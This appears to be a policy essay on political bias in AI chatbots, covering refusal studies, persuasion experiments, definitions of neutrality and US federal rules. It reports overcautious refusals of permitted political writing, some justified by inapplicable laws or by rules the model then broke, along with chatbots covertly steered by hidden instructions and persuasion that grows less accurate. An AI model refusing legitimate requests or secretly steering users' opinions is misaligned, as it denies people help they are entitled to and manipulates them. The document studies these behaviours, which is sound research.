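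The requests concerned five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each country, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, and repeated every request five times. They collected 13,524 responses, excluding technical failures.

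The Board's main refusal rates, 34% for the restrictive countries and 14% for the others, cover only the two requests for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.8 to 27) because the study covered only ten countries. There was no such gap for other requests. The models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence.

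The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals cited laws that did not apply to the user. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarch. Other refusals cited rules that the model did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers about Turkey's president, and in one reply it claimed that it would not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about King Charles III.

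The Board could not determine why the models refused. It thinks training texts, post-training and companies' worries about liability may all contribute. *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the study by Board member Suzor, says that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

Two of the results support him. Google's two models behaved very differently, which would be odd if Google had a policy of protecting foreign governments. And Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer countries. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, so caution about local law is a poor explanation. The model may have learned to treat anything related to the dispute over Taiwan as sensitive.

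### China's rules and Chinese models

China's government has put its intent to steer AI models in writing. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies' models must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

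A 2024 technical document made these duties measurable. The developer keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse all political questions, because the model must give acceptable answers to some of them.

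The Oversight Board's results for DeepSeek fit these rules. DeepSeek refused requests for critical flyers and poems about restrictive countries roughly as often as Meta's Llama did, and less often than Claude Sonnet 4, so its refusals alone would not identify it as Chinese. But all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's, and neither model ever agreed that there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions on Turkey were favourable, so it did not defer to every restrictive government.

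The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service, mostly on American servers, and switched off the service's content filters. The favourable opinions therefore seem to come from the models themselves and not from a filter on DeepSeek's app, so a foreign company that builds a product on either model would get them too. The test can't separate the effect of the rules from that of Chinese state media in the training texts. Both DeepSeek models were also mostly favourable about Cambodia, whose government the Chinese rules do not mention, so the training texts probably contributed.

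### Is a refusal censorship?

A person who can't get a limerick about Xi Jinping from Claude can write one or ask Grok. Nobody has removed anything she published or stopped her from publishing. A company also has an interest in what its product writes, and may decline a request as a printer may turn down a job. On this view, a refusal is poor service, and competition is the remedy. The Board's own results support this argument, because two of the ten models refused none of the requests for critical flyers and poems.

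The counterargument is that many people never choose a model. Businesses and public bodies build products on a few foundation models, so a model's refusal can reappear in every product built on it. The user of a writing tool may not know which model it runs on, and if she reads in its reply that the law forbids her flyer, she may believe it. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China. The Chinese government cannot ban their flyer in Australia, but a tool that refuses to write it partly has the effect of a ban.

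The Board says this could amount to censorship by proxy, whether or not anyone intended it. In the American Enterprise Institute article *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) also calls the refusals censorship, though he acknowledges that their cause is unresolved. He considers the refusals a better documented problem than the ideological distortions that worry the FTC, whose examples are nearly all hypothetical.

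Both stretch the term "censorship by proxy", which requires a government's involvement. There is no evidence that Thailand or Saudi Arabia asked Google or Anthropic for anything. If a model refuses because training has made it cautious, it does harm, but no one is censoring it. If companies disclosed the requests they receive from governments, as the Board recommends, the disclosures might show that some of the refusals resulted from those requests.

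The case for calling a refusal censorship is much stronger in China, where the state orders companies to suppress certain answers, which is censorship in the strict sense. The order covers every chatbot that a company may lawfully offer to the public, so a user in Beijing who switches to another one faces the same rules, unlike a user in Brisbane.

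## Whether a biased AI model changes what people think

A biased model could change people's opinions in three ways. It could argue for one side in a political conversation because its owner told it to. It could give slanted help with an ordinary task, such as drafting a post, so that the user's opinion moves towards that slant. It could also narrow what people consider by leaving out a candidate or an argument. Researchers have studied the first way, open persuasion, the most and found the largest effects from it. But the fourth premise depends at least as much on the other two, because few companies tell their chatbots to argue for one side.

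### Models told to persuade

In the largest experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, or 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with that side. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the shift.

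*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reported similar experiments on real elections. The researchers randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where voters' opinions of the candidates may have been less fixed. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

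These effects are larger than those of typical political adverts, but it is unclear whether they would carry over to real campaigns. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and this may have made them more guarded than they would be with their usual chatbot. Being in a study probably also made them pay more attention.

American research confirms that one conversation can have a large effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against people's views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary between people. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Velez and colleagues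 also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) for the finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to persuade people more than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

### What makes a model persuasive?

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many factual claims it made. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values, and the most effective was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. That instruction was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

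Post-training also made a large difference. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart. By comparison, ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points.

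Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each person. This weakens the idea that a company's knowledge of its users gives it a special power to persuade them. The result for the small Llama model also shows that persuasive AI is not limited to the largest firms, whose main advantage is that so many people already use their products.

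Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

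However, when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both December papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that models were particularly inaccurate when they supported right-wing positions, which they link to imbalances in what the models "know".

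### Slanted help with ordinary tasks

A model can influence people without being told to. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an early study of the Biden–Trump contest, found that some voters moved towards Biden after talking to models that had not been instructed to persuade them. Aldahoul and colleagues later randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model, and the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. This result comes closest to the critics' concern because it is about the positions models already have.

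Other experiments used models that were deliberately given a political slant. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. Each person used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which. In one task, they played a mayor who had to divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. After consulting the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. After consulting the liberal version, Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

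In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative version usually left opinions further to the right than the neutral version did. On topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral version moved both parties to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the task, so the changes may not have lasted.

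Writing aids can have a similar effect. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one answer, which affected both their writing and their answers to a later survey. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), published in *Science Advances*, extended the test to 2,582 people and to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, opinions moved about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

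The half-point shift is about as large as the one from the openly persuasive UBI conversation. But the researchers had chosen the subject and made the assistant consistently one-sided, whereas most commercial chatbots lean only mildly when tested. In ordinary use, such as writing an email to a plumber, autocomplete doesn't suggest arguments about the death penalty.

### What a model leaves out

The evidence that AI models narrow the range of ideas people consider is weaker. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they kept some control over what they wrote, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

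Fisher and colleagues' budget task suggests how a biased model influences people in a conversation. The liberal and conservative versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, which they could do without saying anything false. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society.

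Omissions are common in real answers about elections. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an audit of how well AI platforms answer voters' questions. Factual errors fell to zero in the 2026 tests, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop. A chatbot can therefore be accurate and still leave out some of voters' options, though this is evidence of political bias only if the missing candidates tend to come from one side.

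### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

The best test of secret persuasion in everyday use is the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used the normal version. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

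The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. It shifted a hypothetical vote on UBI by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for the people who never got the argument. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per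 conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Covert persuasion also made the chatbot a less attractive product. People in the biased group rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a company can easily change users' minds with a secret line in a system prompt. It is weaker evidence about a model that a company has trained to persuade, or about one that leans the same way on every subject. In a smaller test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to be positive about social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore have a lasting effect if people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

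### Do warnings help?

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that these models may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Telling people which side the model would argue for gave no significant extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, so it seems to have made people sceptical of the argument rather than the technology.

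In the *Science Advances* experiments, however, warning people about the writing assistant's bias did not reduce its influence. One possible reason is that people can recognise and resist an argument in a conversation, but may mistake an autocomplete suggestion for their own thought. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about half of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, but it appeared to influence them as much as those who did not.

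The evidence on whether knowing about AI makes people less susceptible to a model's bias is also mixed. Fisher and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but the sample was small. Aldahoul and colleagues found that familiarity with language models made no difference. A warning also works only if someone displays it, and a company secretly steering its model would have no reason to do so.

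### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

In a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those 50 and older. Of the people using chatbots this way, 76% had asked about candidates' positions, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote.

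Broader survey questions produce higher figures. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to ask chatbots for political information. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics, which implies that up to 44% sometimes do.

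Politics is a small part of chatbot use, according to conversation records. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who use Claude may differ from the much larger number who use ChatGPT.

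### From one conversation to an electorate

The table gives a rough estimate of what these effects might mean for an election with 100 million voters, comparing chatbots that have a mild political lean with chatbots that openly campaign.

| Assumption | Mild lean | Open campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who discuss the election with a chatbot | 8% | 40% |
| Shift immediately after an experimental conversation | 3.5 points | 9.4 points |
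| Length and attention, compared with the experiment | Half | The same |
| Share of the shift that lasts until election day | 40% | 40% |
| Share that survives competing messages | Half | Half |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.028 points | 0.75 points |
| Voters who switch | 28,000 | 750,000 |

The figure for a mild lean is 0.08 × 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.028. The 8% comes from Pew, and the 40% is the highest figure in the surveys that the Princeton researchers cited. The opinion shifts come from Aldahoul and colleagues and from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose follow-up also supplies the rate of decay. The two halvings are guesses. The calculation also assumes that every chatbot favours the same side, that each voter has one conversation, and that a one-point change in opinion means that one voter in 100 switches.

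Some of these assumptions probably make the result too small. The effects of several conversations could add up, and halving the result for competing messages may count their effect twice, because participants in the follow-up had already spent a month hearing other arguments. Other assumptions probably make the result too large, since committed partisans may change their opinion of a policy without changing their vote.

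About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. If a hidden instruction shifted their votes by 1 percentage point, as in the field experiment's hypothetical UBI vote, the electorate would move by roughly 0.25 points, or 250,000 people. But the true effect could be zero, and it would probably be smaller in a contest between well-known candidates.

Even the smallest of these shifts could matter in a very close race. In an electorate of six million, 0.028 percentage points is about 1,700 voters, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Few elections are that close. A shift as large as the one estimated for open campaigning would decide many more, but a company could hardly keep such a campaign secret, and it might lose users.

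### Is everyday use more or less dangerous than the laboratory?

Sceptics can argue that the experiments remove people's main protection, which is choosing their sources. A conservative who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can switch to Grok or stop asking about politics. Few people would spend nine minutes debating a policy with a chatbot unless a researcher asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own results, although their participants averaged seven turns when they could have stopped after two and still been paid. Most conversations with chatbots are also about work, homework or shopping, where a political lean has little chance to appear.

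The first reply is that AI models have so many users that even a tiny share of conversations is a very large number. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compares this with Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw. That figure did not convince people who thought the platform could sway elections.

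People's trust in chatbots is another reason for concern. In Pew's survey, 71% of the people who used chatbots for election information had used them to check whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate. A biased chatbot can therefore affect how people judge their other sources. Trust can also grow with use. On Velez and colleagues' platform, it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before the experiment began.

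Critics also argue that a general lean would reach people far more often than a hidden argument about UBI, because it could appear in answers about schools, crime, housing and history. This is the best objection to the field experiment, which tested a single issue. But people in that experiment who got more arguments were no more persuaded than those who got fewer, so repetition may add less than critics expect. Outside auditors would also have more answers in which to detect a general lean, and sycophancy would weaken it for users who reveal their politics.

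The experiments therefore support the claim that a biased model can change what people think, but they do not establish that the mild political lean of today's chatbots is doing so on a large scale. A direct test would randomly assign people to use a neutral model or one with a general lean for several months, then compare their opinions on many subjects.

The risk may be greatest in minor elections. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a New York Times report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. Someone who does this for a county council race may have heard nothing else about the candidates, and the effect of the chatbot's answer has little time to fade before they vote. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots do recommend candidates. None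 of the experiments tested the effect of asking for a recommendation while filling out a ballot.

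## Political neutrality as a standard and as a legal requirement

Demanding political neutrality is the obvious remedy if slanted models can change opinions. Since July 2025, the US government has demanded it of the models it buys, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal would extend a version of this demand to models sold to the public. Nearly everyone in the dispute claims to want neutrality, but they define it differently, and a model that is neutral by one definition can fail badly by another.

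### Five meanings of neutrality

A model could be neutral by giving both sides equal space in each answer. It could give equally good help to a conservative and a progressive who make mirrored requests. It could decline to take sides, either by refusing to answer or by describing a dispute without giving a verdict. It could give the most accurate answer available, even if it reflects badly on one party. Or it could let the user choose the viewpoint, and argue as a socialist or a libertarian when asked.

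The table applies these standards to two questions. The first, whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 election, has a settled answer. Courts, recounts and Donald Trump's own attorney general found no fraud large enough to change the result. The second, whether abortion should be legal, depends on values, so evidence alone can't settle it.

| Standard | Did fraud cost Trump the 2020 election? | Should abortion be legal? |
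|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | Gives a false claim as much room as the evidence against it | Sets out both positions at similar length |
| Same treatment of mirrored requests | Writes equally good essays for "yes" and "no", or refuses both | Writes equally good essays for each side |
| Declining to take sides | Withholds the answer | Describes the debate without a verdict |
| Accuracy, whatever its political effect | Answers "no" | Corrects factual errors but cannot decide the question |
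| Choice left to the user | Argues for the answer the user wants | Argues for the position the user picks |

The user gets most of what she needs on abortion under every standard except accuracy, but only accuracy reliably gives her the right answer about the election.

A natural compromise is to require accuracy on facts and balance on values, but someone then has to decide which questions are factual and which are about values. Economists disagree about the factual question of whether immigration lowers wages, and people who agree about wages can still disagree about border policy. The people who classify the questions may also have a stake in the result. Trump, whose administration would enforce any federal standard of truthfulness, still maintains that he won the 2020 election.

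The standards also conflict on pure questions of value. Suppose a student asks for an essay against abortion. A forceful, one-sided essay passes the mirrored test if the model would argue just as forcefully for the other side, but it fails the test of equal space. If the model adds a long rebuttal that she didn't ask for, it gives both sides equal space but overrides her choice of viewpoint. The student also has to be the one who chooses the viewpoint, because a model that guesses her politics and writes to match them is being sycophantic, even if it produces the same essay.

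### Can a model be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is itself a political position, so the midpoint between left and right is not neutral. Taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. Nobody could verify that a model was completely neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. And because a model picks its words by probability, it could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular conversation.

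The argument about moderates applies to a model that recommends a compromise on abortion, but not to one that only describes both positions. The argument about inaction applies better to states than to chatbots. A country may decide who wins a war by staying out of it, but almost nothing a chatbot could write, including a refusal to give its opinion of abortion, would change abortion law. The difficulty of checking intentions is a more serious problem, because the federal rules depend on intentions.

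Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control:

| Technique | What it involves | Qualities it lacks, by their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Giving no answer | Usefulness, user control |
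| Avoidance | Giving related facts instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving much the same answer whatever background information comes with the question | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user with a model that shares her bias | Safety, fairness |
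| System transparency | Disclosing the bias of the whole model | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

No technique has all five qualities. Uniform neutrality comes closest, and it would also rule out most political sycophancy. Only reasonable pluralism and diversity among models offer both fairness and user control. Pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Diversity works only if the models really differ, and nearly all of them lean the same way on American political questions.

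Avoiding a political question can mislead users in a less obvious way. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that the current share is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that the user may take this factual answer as an endorsement of 30%.

### The rules for models that the government buys

Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only what federal agencies buy. According to the text in the Federal Register, the government should be wary of regulating how privately sold models work. Agencies may buy only language models whose development followed two principles:

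- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

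Truth-seeking corresponds to accuracy, one of the five standards. The neutrality principle combines two others, declining to take sides and leaving the choice to the user, since it allows a model to argue for a partisan position if the user asks.

Most of the lean that researchers have measured probably comes from training texts and from post-training that nobody designed to be partisan. Because the second principle contains the word "intentionally", a lean of that kind doesn't seem to break it, however large it is. A deliberate slant can also comply if the company discloses it, for example by showing the agency the system prompt.

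The two principles can conflict because the order takes a position on some disputed ideas. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but researchers can test whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names. A model that accurately reported evidence of such discrimination would follow the first principle, but an official might think it violated the second.

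*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 11 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how agencies should apply the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must include the two principles in new contracts for language models and should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

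Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask about changes the company made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado and China. If a company refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the July order the company then pays for removing the model.

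OMB neither chooses a test nor sets a score that a model must reach. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In practice, the rules require documentation more than neutral answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its short answers to the Washington Post, but it could apparently still qualify if OpenAI filed the right documents and had not planned the slant.

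Supporters of the order can argue that a buyer may set terms, and an agency that wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to avoid one that campaigns for a political side. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF's *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a comment that opposes the FTC's plan, accepts that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself procures. The line between buying and regulating is less clear in practice. When he signed the order, Trump urged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company could give agencies a separate system prompt, but retraining a model for one customer is expensive, so changes made for the government could easily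 reach the company's other users too.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is mainly about state laws. In it, he objected that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. He also directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The FTC published its response on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

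The agency enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decisions. Earlier AI cases under this law concerned boasts about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The new proposal applies the law to the aims a company builds into a model. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

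1. AI companies market their systems as tools that aim for the best answer the technology allows. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers believe this and rely on the answers, for advice about relationships as well as for homework. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.
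3. A company might nevertheless design its model to pursue some other aim without telling users, such as correcting what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. The gap between the promise and the design is likely to mislead consumers about something they care about, so the company may have broken Section 5, whatever its motive.
5. The company can avoid this by disclosing the other aim, because consumers then know what they are getting.

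The further a model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The target is deliberate steering, which the FTC separates from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits (Inside Privacy, 2026). Users may also ask for inaccuracy, and IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes the FTC's acknowledgement that someone might prefer entertainment to truth.

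At the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed, the official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. By early December, there was no sign that the agency had adopted it. Adoption would not create a new legal duty, and the FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and defend its legal theory in court.

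### Colorado's law

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with discrimination in automated decisions, not the political opinions of chatbots. The FTC objects that the law gives companies a reason to steer their systems secretly.

Suppose an AI tool scores job applicants, and its most accurate scores would recommend 60% of one ethnic group and 40% of another. The developer, fearing liability for the gap, adjusts the scores so that the tool recommends 50% of each group, but still advertises it as the best predictor of performance. Under the FTC's theory, the developer is deceiving the employers who buy the tool. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's conclusion that a state law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and that federal law overrides state law to the extent of the conflict.

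By the time the FTC wrote this, Colorado had replaced the law. xAI sued over the original version on April 9, 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and on April 27 a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the law. In May the legislature passed a new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

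In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) finds a flaw in this argument. The developer in the example could adjust the scores and tell the employers, which would satisfy both governments. The FTC proposes disclosure as the remedy, so it can't also argue that Colorado makes deception unavoidable. This objection seems decisive unless a state requires a change and forbids companies to mention it. The three groups that filed the EFF comment write that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception.

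Consumer lawyers also dispute the premise that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate, which NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls false. In some cases the premise is plainly false. For example, if past managers underrated good workers from one group, a tool trained on their ratings will repeat the mistake, and adjusting its scores will improve its predictions. In other cases an adjustment would make the predictions worse, so the FTC cannot assume either result.

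### Would the government become a judge of truth?

Civil liberties groups mainly object that the FTC would end up deciding which answers are true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF compare the policy to a hypothetical one in which an agency declares that newspapers promise the truth and that readers rely on that promise. Any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim would then have to change how it edits or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that almost nobody would call this consumer protection, and that a later commission could use the same power against models whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked.

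Free-market groups share the objection. The Cato Institute compares the proposal to the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute agrees with the agency that conflicting state laws are a problem, citing a count of more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending nationwide. But it wants Congress to address the problem, and it opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

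A defender of the proposal can reply that the FTC would compare a product with its advertising and would not have to judge whether any answer is true. Suppose a company promises to search the whole web but hides results that criticise its owner. A court could find that the company misled its users without deciding whether the criticism was fair.

That answer works where the promise is specific, but it fails for much of what people ask. A request for advice about a marriage, for example, has no single best reply against which to measure a distortion. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to things a court can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. A rule that narrow would be easy to defend, but it would not cover most of the political lean that worries conservatives.

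### Where are the deceived consumers?

Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, likens the proposal to the agency's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. His main complaint is that the proposal "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer".

The FTC must identify a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people, but as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, acknowledges in its comment, the agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. Sayyed thinks the agency hasn't shown that companies made such a claim. The law normally ignores vague boasts such as "Meet your thinking partner", and when a promise is only implied, the FTC usually needs surveys or similar evidence that consumers inferred it. The 90% figure is evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not that they have any particular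 belief about how companies train them. The agency's evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is also thin, since by Sayyed's account it rests on a single news story about one employee's remarks.

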